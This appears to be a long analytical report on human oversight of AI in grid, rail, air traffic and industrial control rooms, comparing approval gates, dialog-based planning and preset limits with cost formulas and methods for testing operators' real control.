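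Gamble and Gao reported that the savings grew from 12 percent to around 30 percent over about nine months as the AI gathered more data. The 40 percent reported in 2016 came from a different system and test, so the figures don't show whether direct control saved more than recommendations did.

Both companies went from recommendations that people carried out by hand to automatic control. They could have tried a step in between, in which the operator approves each action with one click and the system carries it out. That would have removed the manual work, but operators would still have been interrupted for a new decision every five minutes, which might have been too often.

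### Rail, air traffic and nuclear plants

Supervised automation in control rooms is older than modern AI. In British signaling centers, software called automatic route setting has directed trains since the late 1980s. It works out from the timetable which train should go first, then sets the signals and points. Signalers watch and intervene if they disagree. A separate interlocking system blocks conflicting routes, whether the software or a signaler requests them.

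Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2015), in *Impact of automation*, compared this arrangement with two less automated ones in a simulator, under normal and disrupted conditions. Signallers reported less workload as automation increased, even during disruptions, and their performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation. The disruptions were railway problems rather than software failures, so the result is weak evidence of how well signallers would take over if the software failed.

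Air traffic control over England and Wales has used iFACTS, a tool with an element of dialog, since 2011. It predicts aircraft paths up to 18 minutes ahead and warns of possible conflicts. Controllers can also use it to test an instruction before giving it, for instance to see whether a climb would bring an aircraft too close to another. GridOptions still couldn't evaluate an operator's own ideas in this way when Leyli-abadi and colleagues examined it. But iFACTS doesn't develop a plan of its own over several turns.

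Nuclear plants have started with uses of AI that are further removed from plant control. In 2024, the utility PG&E announced that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use generative AI to search technical documents. Staff decide what to do with the results. Regulators are also preparing for AI that monitors plants in real time. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise, with no actual deployment, in which the OECD's nuclear agency brought experts together to work through such a case and a mock submission to regulators.

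| System | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Document search at Diablo Canyon | Staff | Staff |
| iFACTS | The controller, who can test instructions first | The controller instructs the pilot |
| GridOptions | The operator, who compares strategies | The operator orders the switching |
| Google cooling from 2016 | Operators, who vet recommendations | Operators |
| Google cooling from 2018 | The AI, within limits set by operators | The control system |
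| Optimizer since 2025 | The AI | The AI |
| Automatic route setting | The software, unless the signaller intervenes | The software |

### What the deployments have in common

In these cases, software acts by itself when decisions are frequent, narrow and fairly easy to correct, or when a separate system blocks dangerous actions. People still make the less routine decisions where a mistake could spread. This division fits the earlier workload calculations.

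The table has no example of full dialog-based planning or of an approval gate where the system itself carries out the approved action. GridOptions and Google's first cooling system are similar to gates, but people carry out the actions themselves. This may make them think harder about each action, but it also makes good advice easier to ignore. The seven systems are too few to show what control rooms generally do, and companies are more likely to publicize a tool that worked than one they gave up.

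The published results are mostly about the technology's benefits. Google reported energy use, and Viebahn and colleagues reported lower loads on congested lines. The reports on Google's cooling, GridOptions and the Optimizer leave out how many wrong actions operators stopped, how many they missed, and how well they took over when the AI failed. All three reports come from people who built the system or work for the company using it, so an outside audit could add a lot.

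The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, including serious and irreversible disruptions to critical infrastructure. But if an operator rejects a switching proposal because it would endanger a repair crew, the provider has no incident to report.

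## Which decisions call for a gate, a dialog, both or neither?

Companies have mostly let software act by itself when decisions are frequent, narrow and easy to correct. Many control-room decisions have only some of these features, so designers have to look at them more closely before choosing an arrangement. A switching order, for instance, may be rare and risky but still have to go out within minutes.

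### Six features of a decision

| Feature | Let the AI act within limits | Use a gate | Use dialog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the last time to decide | Seconds | Minutes | Hours |
| Reversibility | Operators can undo it quickly | They can't | Some plans are easier to undo than others |
| Possible loss | Small | Large | Large, and it depends on the plan |
| Number of proposals | Hundreds a day | A few an hour | A few a day |
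| What the operator knows that the AI doesn't | Little | A fact that could rule out a proposal | A lot that should shape the plan |
| Goals | Agreed and measurable | Agreed | In dispute |

Time can override every other consideration, because a review is useless if it ends after the decision is due. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, analyzed an extreme case in which an engine alert appears during an aircraft's takeoff run. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognize the alert, judge the situation and start to brake. Above a critical speed, the standard rule is to take off anyway. Inagaki compared the expected losses, allowing for false alerts and for pilots who misjudge the situation or hesitate, and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the final say. The pilot should decide while the aircraft is far below the critical speed, but if the aircraft is very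 close to it and the pilot might hesitate, the computer should decide.

Inagaki also describes a study by Furukawa and colleagues that used a computer to simulate both an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant and its operators. On average, the procedure finished soonest when the automation acted unless the operator vetoed it. The operator's workload was lowest when the automation acted first and reported afterwards. Requiring approval was not the best option on either measure.

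Reversibility matters because operators can correct a reversible mistake afterwards. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a software agent whose developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval and scrolling never does. A language model judges the cases in between, such as clicking a button. Under one rule in *CASEL* (2026), software tries risky reversible actions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and sends risky irreversible ones to a person. On a power grid, the simulator can serve as the sandbox. Fixed labels would be unsafe there, because operators who open a line may be unable to close it again in an emergency.

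The operator's own knowledge is a reason to involve them only if it is good enough to change the decision. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) analyzes whether it is at an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and flushing a tank that still contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can climb up and look first, but if the tank is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

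Operators remember roughly when they last filled each tank, and estimate that they judge its state correctly 90 percent of the time. Even when an operator believes that a tank still contains milk, there is a 99.8 percent chance that the alert is right. In that case, flushing the tank costs about 11 shekels on average and inspecting it about 748, so the operator should always flush. By contrast, a grid operator who knows that a repair crew is at a substation has reliable information that the AI lacks.

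Disputed goals favor dialog because an operator who can only approve or reject a plan cannot change how the AI weighs the goals. Mussi and colleagues give the example of an airspace sector that could take more aircraft, but this would mean more work for its controller and a higher risk of a critical event. A supervisor can explore that trade-off with an AI, but if the airlines and the air traffic organization disagree about it, someone with authority over the policy has to decide.

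"Neither" can also mean that people do the work by hand. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI performs poorly in crises unlike those in its training data. They want people to set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds in such cases. If half of an AI's proposals are wrong, operators may do better to switch it off than to review them.

### When is a gate worth its cost?

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It combines each one's chances of missing a failure or raising a false alarm with the prior chance of a failure and the costs and benefits of each outcome. The same ingredients give a rule for gates. A gate is worthwhile if

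$$p\,d\,L > r + w + (1-p)\,f\,C.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a proposal is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the operator catches a wrong one, and $L$ is the loss that catching it avoids. On the right, $r$ is the cost of the review, $w$ is the cost of the delay, $f$ is the share of sound proposals that the operator refuses, and $C$ is the cost of each such refusal.

Suppose that 1 percent of proposals are wrong and the operator catches half of them. A two-minute review costs 5 euros, and the delay costs 50 euros. The operator also refuses 2 percent of sound proposals, and each refusal costs 2,000 euros because the next-best remedy is more expensive. The right side is then 5 + 50 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 2,000, or about 95 euros per proposal.

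| | A wrong action costs 200,000 euros | A wrong action costs 2,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Operator catches 50% of errors | Gate saves 1,000 euros and costs 95 | Gate saves 10 euros and costs 95 |
| Operator catches 5% of errors | Gate saves 100 euros and costs 95 | Gate saves 1 euro and costs 95 |

If an error could cost 200,000 euros, the company should use the gate. If it could cost only 2,000 euros, the company should let the AI act within a safe envelope and accept an average loss of 20 euros per proposal. But the loss may be this small only because of the envelope, since an AI that could switch any line in the region might do far more damage. The calculation therefore holds only if ordinary engineering enforces the envelope's limits.

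If the catch rate falls to 5 percent, the gate barely pays for itself even when a mistake costs 200,000 euros, and a slightly longer review would make it cost more than it saves. A company that has never measured its operators' catch rate therefore can't tell whether such a gate is worth having.

The loss in the formula is the difference in damage between carrying out the wrong action and refusing it. If an overloaded line will trip even after a refusal, catching the error prevents much less than the full damage.

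The catch rate may also depend on how many other proposals have gates. Suppose an operator receives 50 proposals in a shift. Two could cost 200,000 euros each if wrong, and the other 48 could cost 2,000 each. If the operator reviews only the two, catches half of the errors and has the same costs as before, the gates are worth about 1,800 euros. If reviewing all 50 lowers the catch rate to 5 percent, the gates lose about 4,500 euros. Researchers have little data on how much catch rates fall as volume rises, but even a moderate fall would be a reason to take unimportant proposals out of the queue.

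### What the calculation leaves out

A rare catastrophe can have the same expected cost as a smaller, likelier loss. A one-in-a-million chance of a blackout that costs a billion euros has an expected cost of 1,000 euros, and so does a 1 percent chance of losing 100,000 euros. A grid company can absorb the second loss many times, while the blackout could kill people. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value, and a company might reasonably choose to avoid the worst outcome even if doing so costs a lot on average. But a gate alone is weak protection, because an operator who catches half of the errors only halves the risk. It would be safer for ordinary grid software to block any action that could cause such a blackout, even if a person has approved it.

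The error rate is also hard to know in advance. An AI that is wrong 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of making 300 proposals without a mistake, so a company can't use a clean record of that length to rule out the error rate assumed in the example. For rare situations, such as two lines failing during a storm, the company may have no record.

The formula doesn't cover accountability either. Douer and colleagues also asked five people at the cheese factory to judge a scenario in which an operator followed a false alert on a busy morning and ruined about 2,000 liters of milk. The shift supervisor in the scenario had filled the tank half an hour earlier but was out of the room. The factory's own operator thought the operator in the scenario had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The other four, who were the shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality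 manager and a production worker, all put the responsibility on the operator.

Douer and colleagues compare these opinions with a measure of causal responsibility:

$$\text{Resp} = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

Here $X$ is the operator's action, $Y$ is the system's output and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about the action that remains once the output is known. An operator who follows the best strategy flushes the tank at every alert, so no uncertainty remains and the ratio is zero. Five people at one factory can't show how managers in general assign blame, but the mismatch is relevant to approval gates. If an operator would be right to approve nearly everything, the company shouldn't keep the gate just to have someone to hold responsible. The people who chose the limits and accepted the AI's error rate had more influence on the result.

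The supervisor said the operator could have called to check. But with 30 tanks, the factory gets about 144 alerts a day, and only about one a month is false. Even if a check always caught the mistake, checking every alert would be worthwhile only if each check cost less than about 1.3 shekels. Software could do it more cheaply. A full tank normally lasts four hours, so if the factory recorded each refill, the system could hold back only the alerts that come suspiciously soon after a refill.

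### Dialog first, then one gate on the whole plan

Designers can combine dialog with a gate by having the operator develop a plan with the AI and then approve all of it at once. *Osprey* (2025) describes an AI framework for particle accelerators that supports this. The AI first writes out the complete plan, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything changes on the accelerator. An agent that plans and acts one step at a time offers few natural points for such a review. Users can also turn plan approval on or off with a short command, which is convenient for harmless tasks. But a grid company should probably not let a busy operator turn off the gate for switching orders.

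Some plans need another check along the way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) discusses where to place approvals as part of the economics of delegating work to AI. If an error affects only the step where it occurs, and every step has the same risks and costs, the rule above gives the same answer for every step. But errors in a switching plan can spread, because each step changes the grid for the next one. One well-placed check may then be worth more than the others, since it can stop an early mistake before later steps build on it. After approving an eight-step plan, an operator might therefore check it once more at a safe stopping point halfway through.

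The main weakness is that the planner approves a plan they helped to make. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people used language-model agents for everyday tasks and could help with both planning and execution. Their involvement helped to fix imperfect plans, but it didn't make their trust match the quality of the results. It also took a lot of mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions and made some plans worse.

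By the end of a dialog, the planner has usually fixed the errors they can see. Suppose the dialog halves the error rate to 0.5 percent, and the planner then catches only 5 percent of the remaining errors at the gate. With a possible loss of 200,000 euros, the gate saves an average of 50 euros per plan. The review and delay cost at least 55 euros, even if the planner never refuses a sound plan. The planner should still confirm the commit step, since the grid may have changed, but the company shouldn't count this confirmation as an independent check.

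### Standing limits, with gates for exceptions

Operators can also use dialog to agree on what the AI may do without asking. The AI acts within these limits, and only exceptions go to a gate. Mussi and colleagues describe a version for railways in which AI reschedules trains automatically, while supervisors adjust its priorities and delay thresholds.

On a grid, the limits might allow the AI to switch at four named substations if no crew is working there and every line would stay below 90 percent of its limit after any single failure. The operator could draft these limits and have the AI replay the previous month under them, showing which actions it would have taken alone and which it would have sent to a person. If the AI would have acted alone where the operator would have refused, the operator could tighten the limits and run the replay again.

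*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes that an agent ask a person if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a preset budget. The first condition is the least reliable for a control room, because an AI with a wrong forecast may be very confident. Grid software should apply the limits using simulations and the maintenance schedule rather than the AI's confidence.

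Good limits also make the remaining gates more useful. If one exception in ten is wrong and a mistake costs only 2,000 euros, an operator who catches half of the errors still saves an average of 100 euros per proposal. With the other numbers unchanged, that is slightly more than the gate costs. The operator also sees errors often enough to expect them.

People who oversee AI may prefer this arrangement. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 experienced graders 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers. Most started regrading every answer, which they found inefficient and frustrating. When they designed their own interfaces, all four groups added ways to sort or group the answers so they could concentrate on the important ones. Two groups deliberately left out an accept-or-reject decision for each answer.

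The weak point is deciding where to set the limits. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) describes mathematically how giving an AI more room to act alone reduces the burden of involving people but increases exposure to unreviewed errors. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. Limits can also go out of date when the company builds a new line. A series of small actions may add up to a large change even if each is within the limits, so the limits should also cover the total change over an hour or a day.

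*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes agents whose users set the conditions for approval in advance. It leaves open how to keep those users from losing interest and approving without thinking, and how an agent can recognize a consequential action that nobody listed. Both problems are serious on a grid. An action that needs approval may be the hardest decision of the day, and the request reaches an operator who hasn't been following the AI's routine work. When the AI asks for approval, it should therefore tell the operator which limit the action would break and what it has recently done in that area.

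### An approver who wasn't in the dialog

A second approver addresses the problem of planners approving their own plans. In the earlier example, the dialog left an error rate of 0.5 percent. If a colleague catches half of the remaining errors, the gate saves 500 euros per plan, compared with 50 when planners approve their own. If the colleague shares the planner's assumptions and catches only 10 percent, the gate saves 100 euros, which barely covers the cost.

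An approver therefore needs more than absence from the dialog to be independent. They should first look at the goal and the state of the grid and note what could go wrong, then read the plan, and read the planner's reasons last, so that a persuasive explanation doesn't guide the whole review. They should also check important constraints, such as where a crew is working, against the maintenance schedule. They need the authority to reject the plan, even if the planner is their superior.

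An approver who knows less about the plan may refuse a larger share of sound plans, for example because a detour makes no sense without knowing about the crew. With the same assumed numbers, refusing 10 percent of sound plans would raise the cost of the gate to about 254 euros. The gate would still be worthwhile if the approver caught half of the errors. The approver could reduce needless refusals by asking the planner about anything puzzling before deciding.

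The planner may also become less careful because someone else will check. One of the graders in the study by Faas and colleagues felt safer when they could share responsibility for the outcome. If the planner lets twice as many errors through as a result, a second approver who catches half of them only restores the original error rate. Recording the errors the second approver finds and discussing them with the planner might help prevent this.

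When staff are short, another AI could do useful extra checks, but the second approver would still have to be a person who knows where the crews are. An AI that uses the same grid model as the first would share that model's errors. Some of the graders also wanted to discuss answers with a human-like AI colleague, but Faas and colleagues caution that this could increase bias.

### Three decisions in one control room

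Suppose a grid control room has to decide how to handle the following tasks:

| | Activating reserves | Switching within 20 minutes | Tomorrow's maintenance outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds | 12 minutes | Hours |
| Reversibility | Usually quick to reverse | Uncertain in an emergency | Easy today, harder once work starts |
| Possible loss | Small within limits, large if late | Large | Large |
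| Number of proposals | Many a day | A few a shift | A few a day |
| What the operator knows that the AI doesn't | Little | Where crews are working | Crews, local needs, the reasons for the work |
| Goals | Agreed | Mostly agreed | In dispute |
| Arrangement | AI acts within limits | Gate, after one short round of dialog | Dialog, then a second approver |

**Activating reserves.** When a large power plant trips, other plants and batteries have to replace its output within seconds. Conventional controllers can do this automatically, and an AI might improve how they share the work. A two-minute review would make the response useless, so there is no time for a gate or a dialog. People have to set limits beforehand, such as how fast each plant may change its output, which lines the extra power may load, and how much reserve must remain for the next failure.

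There is no time to ask a person about exceptions either. If the AI proposes an action outside the limits or stops responding, the conventional controller should take over. Operators can review the event later and change the limits if necessary.

**Switching within 20 minutes.** In the earlier case, the line will trip at 14:20 unless the operator orders the switching by 14:12. Suppose the operator notices the warning at 14:02 and excludes the substation where the crew is working. Seconds later, the AI shows two plans that use different substations. The operator compares them and has time to request one change. From 14:09, they should stop revising and either approve a plan or refuse both. If they haven't approved one by 14:12, the system carries out a fallback that operators prepared earlier.

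Whether the gate is worthwhile depends heavily on the fallback. With a possible loss of 200,000 euros and a catch rate of 50 percent, the gate is worth about 905 euros after its costs. If missing the deadline would cost 100,000 euros, even a 1 percent chance that the review causes a miss adds an average cost of 1,000 euros, which is more than the gate is worth. If a fallback costs only 5,000 euros more than the best remedy, the gate remains worthwhile up to an 18 percent chance of running out of time.

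Waiting for a second approver would usually take too long. The exception is switching that affects a neighboring grid, where the neighbor should see the proposal at the same time as the operator.

A maintenance crew needs a power line out of service from 8:00 to 16:00 tomorrow. The maintenance department wants to keep the date because it has booked the crew. Nearby solar parks might have to cut their output, and the operator wants enough spare capacity in case another line fails. The AI can calculate what each option would cost, but it cannot determine whose interest should come first.

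The operator and the AI have hours to compare start times, grid layouts and forecasts. The dialog doesn't have to improve the plan often to be worth the effort. If 20 minutes of the operator's time costs 50 euros, and the operator's knowledge improves one plan in five by 3,000 euros, the average gain is 600 euros per plan. If the departments still disagree, the operator can take the best two or three options to a manager with authority over all of them.

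A colleague who took no part in the dialog then reviews the plan that afternoon. The commit step comes the next morning, when the operator on duty orders the first switch to open. Before that, grid software should test the plan against the latest forecast. If the forecast has moved outside the range the planner considered, the operator should reopen the dialog or postpone the work.

The outage also affects the other two tasks. With the line out, a prepared fallback may overload another line, and the grid may not be able to carry the full output of a reserve plant. The planner should test tomorrow's fallbacks and reserve limits along with the plan, while there are still hours left to replace them.

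## How can one test whether operators are in control?

Whether an approval gate is worth having depends heavily on the share of wrong proposals that operators catch, which a company can't learn from a log of approvals. To test whether its operators are in control, the company has to define control, then create situations in which operators who have it would act differently from operators who don't.

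### What control consists of

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat oversight as a way to reduce risk. They argue that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. All of these come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the task.

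Operators lack power if they have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. They also lack it if their approval is requested after the order has gone out, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls "notification rather than control". Their self-control can fail because they are exhausted, or because the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

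Operators' intentions can stop fitting their role without any ill will. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed them without a proper review. In Poland, job center advisers had the authority to override software that sorted job seekers into categories, but some managers discouraged or forbade it.

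A company can test for each condition:

| Condition | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Have operators reject or change plans at various times before the deadline, and check whether the orders to the grid change |
| Access to the facts | Plant errors in the AI's proposals, and check whether operators can find them with the information on their screens |
| Self-control | Compare how many errors the same people catch at the start and end of a night shift |
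| Fitting intentions | Check whether operators still refuse bad proposals when refusing means extra paperwork or a missed target |

Sterz and colleagues also argue that people who have the power, the facts and self-control are morally responsible for the outcome. By that reasoning, an operator who had thirty seconds to decide and no simulation of the alternative was not fully responsible, even if their approval was logged.

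Meaningful control is a person's real ability to understand, influence and stop what a system does, as distinct from formal authority over it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) presents an account of it, developed with autonomous weapons in mind, that requires "tracking" and "tracing".

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and would behave differently if those reasons were different. For example, software that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A switching plan could similarly avoid a repair crew by luck. To test this, one can run a scenario twice, with the crew at station B in one run and at station C in the other. If the plan switches equipment at station C both times,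 it wasn't responding to the crew's location.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands what it can do and knows that others may hold them responsible for it. It isn't enough if developers know the AI's weaknesses but assume that operators will deal with them, while operators accept responsibility but overestimate the AI. A company could ask developers, operators and managers separately to predict what the AI will do in ten unusual situations and to say who would have to answer for the result. If nobody both predicts well and accepts responsibility, the system fails the test.

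An AI that acts within well-chosen limits could meet both conditions without a person approving each action just before it happens, and a system with an approval gate could still fail both.

It also matters whose reasons the system tracks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system can follow someone's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to follow more distant ones. Tests of single plans would miss, for example, an AI that obeys every constraint operators set but cuts the output of one solar park far more often over a month than company policy allows.

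### What the measures can miss

An auditor could use a checklist, checking for example that there is a stop button and that operators have had training on automation bias. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out that checklists are cheap but can pass oversight that doesn't work. Experiments give better evidence, but they cost more and their results may not carry over to another workplace. As one compromise, they suggest running experiments when a checklist leaves the answer unclear.

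The most direct experiment is to plant wrong proposals among sound ones in a simulator and count how many of the wrong ones the operator refuses. The result is probably too optimistic, because people look harder when they expect a test and designers can only plant errors they have thought of. An operator who refuses everything would also get a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends including correct statements that look surprising and counting any change to them as a mistake. On a power grid, these could be sound proposals that route power around a crew in an unusual way.

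Companies can calculate the override rate, the share of proposals that operators reject, from ordinary logs, but it is weak evidence of control by itself. The approver in the earlier example refused 24 of 1,000 proposals and caught 4 of the 10 wrong ones. Another approver could have the same override rate but catch 9. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

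Review time has a similar weakness. An operator who approves an eight-step plan in two seconds can't have checked it, but one who takes two minutes may have spent part of that time on a phone call. A faster review can also be as accurate as a slower one. In a user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

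Asking operators how sure they are doesn't show whether they are in control. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw an agent whose code contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a defect. They found the defects much more often in some tasks than in others, while their confidence stayed about the same.

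To measure situation awareness, researchers can freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions such as which line is carrying the most load. The questions have to be hard enough to reveal differences between arrangements, and the Idaho participants scored nearly full marks under every one. The method can also underrate an operator who hasn't memorized a value but could find it in two seconds. Operators may also learn from each question what to watch, which could make their later answers better than on a normal shift.

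Timed takeovers test whether operators can act on that awareness. The instructor switches off the AI partway through a problem and measures how long the operator takes to give an order that works. Timing the first order, whether or not it worked, would reward operators for rushing.

A driving experiment shows why researchers should time takeovers rather than ask people whether they feel in control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people drove a simulated car in two ways. In one, the driver and the automation always steered together. In the other, the automation steered until the driver took over. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect them.

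People reacted faster and kept a larger safety margin when they steered together with the automation. But slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. The reaction times are not fully comparable, because the researchers had to define the start of a reaction differently for each way of steering. They present the results as preliminary evidence for their method rather than as general findings.

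The influence rate is the share of executed plans that differ from what the AI would have done unaided. To calculate it, the system has to save the AI's own plan as soon as a problem appears. George and colleagues used a similar measure, the distance between the car's actual path and the automation's planned path. They found no clear difference between the two ways of steering.

The influence rate may be high only because operators keep moving start times by a minute or make good plans worse, and it may be low because they checked the plans and agreed. If the AI learns to read the maintenance schedule, operators will have fewer reasons to change its plans, and the rate will fall although they are no less in control. A more useful test is to simulate each changed plan with and without the operator's changes and record which version was better. The rate is also a poor way to rank dialog against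 approval gates, since dialog gives operators many more chances to change something.

### Telling good from bad, and refusing

An operator may approve a faulty proposal because they can't tell it from a sound one, or despite noticing something odd. Signal detection theory separates these two problems, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

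Suppose every proposal makes the operator suspicious to some degree. Wrong proposals cause more suspicion on average, but some sound ones look bad and some wrong ones look fine. The operator refuses whenever their suspicion passes a threshold. If both kinds of proposal produce bell curves of equal width, two numbers describe the operator:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

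Here $H$ is the share of wrong proposals that the operator refuses, and $F$ is the share of sound proposals that the operator refuses. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A share of 50 percent gives 0, and smaller shares give negative numbers. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the centers of the two curves, and $c$ is how far the threshold lies above their midpoint.

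Suppose a company tests an approver when the AI arrives and again some months later:

| | At the start | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals refused ($H$) | 60% | 40% |
| Sound proposals refused ($F$) | 5% | 2% |
| $\Phi^{-1}(H)$ | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| $\Phi^{-1}(F)$ | −1.64 | −2.05 |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Threshold ($c$) | 0.7 | 1.15 |

The catch rate has fallen by a third mainly because the approver refuses less often. They can still tell good proposals from bad ones almost as well as before, so more training in how to read the simulation would probably do little. It might help more to show them some wrong proposals again, or to make refusing easier.

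Whether the higher threshold is a mistake depends on how often the AI is wrong. With these figures, the approver at first refused a proposal when the warning signs were at least about 4 times as common with wrong proposals as with sound ones, and later only when they were at least about 8 times as common. (This ratio is $e^{d'c}$.) With the costs assumed earlier, the best threshold is about 2 when 1 percent of proposals are wrong, and about 20 when 0.1 percent are. The approver is therefore now too reluctant to refuse if the AI is still wrong 1 percent of the time, but not reluctant enough if that rate has fallen to 0.1 percent. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly finds that leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

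Evidence thresholds also matter when comparing designs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people evaluate hypotheses. Recommendations changed how much evidence people considered sufficient, while people who had help evaluating hypotheses kept about the same threshold as people without AI. As the title suggests, two designs can look equally good overall but lead to different mistakes.

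### How many planted errors are enough?

An operator who catches all ten planted errors may just have been lucky. Someone who misses 10 percent of errors in the long run has a 35 percent chance ($0.9^{10}$) of catching ten in a row. That chance falls below 5 percent at 29 errors ($0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$), so a company needs 29 planted errors without a miss to say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 10 percent. If the operator misses one, the company needs 46. To show that the miss rate is below 1 percent, it needs 299 without a miss.

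These figures generalize only if the errors are a fair sample of what could go wrong. If all 29 involve a crew at the wrong substation, the test doesn't show how operators would handle a wrong transformer rating.

Waiting for real errors would take too long. At one wrong proposal about every four hours, as in the earlier example, 29 errors would take about 15 eight-hour shifts, and someone would have to find the ones the operator missed. Planting errors is faster, but it makes them more common than in real work, which may lower the operator's threshold. Calculating $d'$ helps because $d'$ should depend less than the catch rate on how often errors occur.

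A perfect score can't be used directly, because $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors. An operator who caught 12 out of 12 errors then gets 12.5 out of 13, or 96 percent.

### What the GridOptions test found

TenneT has tested GridOptions with operators in its own control room. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes individual sessions with eight senior operators, all of the tool's users at the time. Each worked through 11 small tasks, and nobody failed any of them. Four operators needed no help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often.

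Three of the eight then used the tool more freely and filled in questionnaires about workload and usability. The researchers chose two who had done very well on the tasks, so that unfamiliarity with the tool wouldn't affect their answers, and one who had done less well, as a check.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69.2 | 8 |
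| Workload | 0 | 3 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |

The test shows that the operators can use the tool and find the switching actions it proposes, and that at least three of them consider it easy to use. Every user took part, so the results don't come only from enthusiasts who volunteered.

The workload score is harder to interpret. Viebahn and colleagues want to use the results as a baseline for future versions, but no version can score below zero. The operators also did their tasks in dedicated sessions, and the researchers note that a more stressful situation might give other results. They expect people with less trust to check the AI more, so a low workload could partly reflect how little the operators checked. The trust score is just as hard to interpret, because 69.2 could be too high or too low depending on how often the tool is right.

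Most importantly, the test included no case in which the AI offered a worse solution, so we don't know whether these operators would notice a bad strategy. The researchers acknowledge that they left out such cases and suggest testing them next, along with how operators recover from mistakes. The operators followed exactly the steps the designers had expected, which is a good sign for the layout of the screens. But an operator who spots a bad strategy would have to depart from those steps, for example by rejecting every option and looking for a remedy by hand.

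The test also didn't compare GridOptions with any alternative, so it can't show whether operators have more control with this tool than with an approval gate, a full dialog or no AI.

### A fair trial of the two designs

In a fair trial, the same operators would use both designs, with the same AI, the same deadlines and equally difficult scenarios. Half would start with the gate and half with dialog, after enough practice to be comfortable with each. The gate should list every change, show what happens after a refusal and have a fallback, because a poorly designed gate would bias the trial toward dialog.

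Researchers can compare the two designs more fairly by planting errors in the AI's data, such as a wrong transformer rating or an outdated forecast, so that the errors affect whatever the AI proposes under both designs. If they put a flaw into one finished plan instead, an operator using dialog might never see that plan.

Some trials should include mistakes by the operators. For example, a misleading handover note could recreate the earlier case of an operator who thinks a crew is at station B when it is at station C. In dialog, this mistake could become a constraint on the plan. At an approval gate, it could lead the operator to refuse a sound plan for station B or approve a dangerous one for station C. A trial with only AI errors would miss the harm that operators can do when they have more influence.

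Since operators don't accept or refuse a plan at a single moment in a dialog, the main measure should be the share of scenarios that end with a safe order given in time. Researchers can determine this by simulating the executed plan with the correct data. An operator who found an excellent plan at 14:13 would have failed, because the deadline was 14:12. Catch rates, awareness and workload would help to explain the result.

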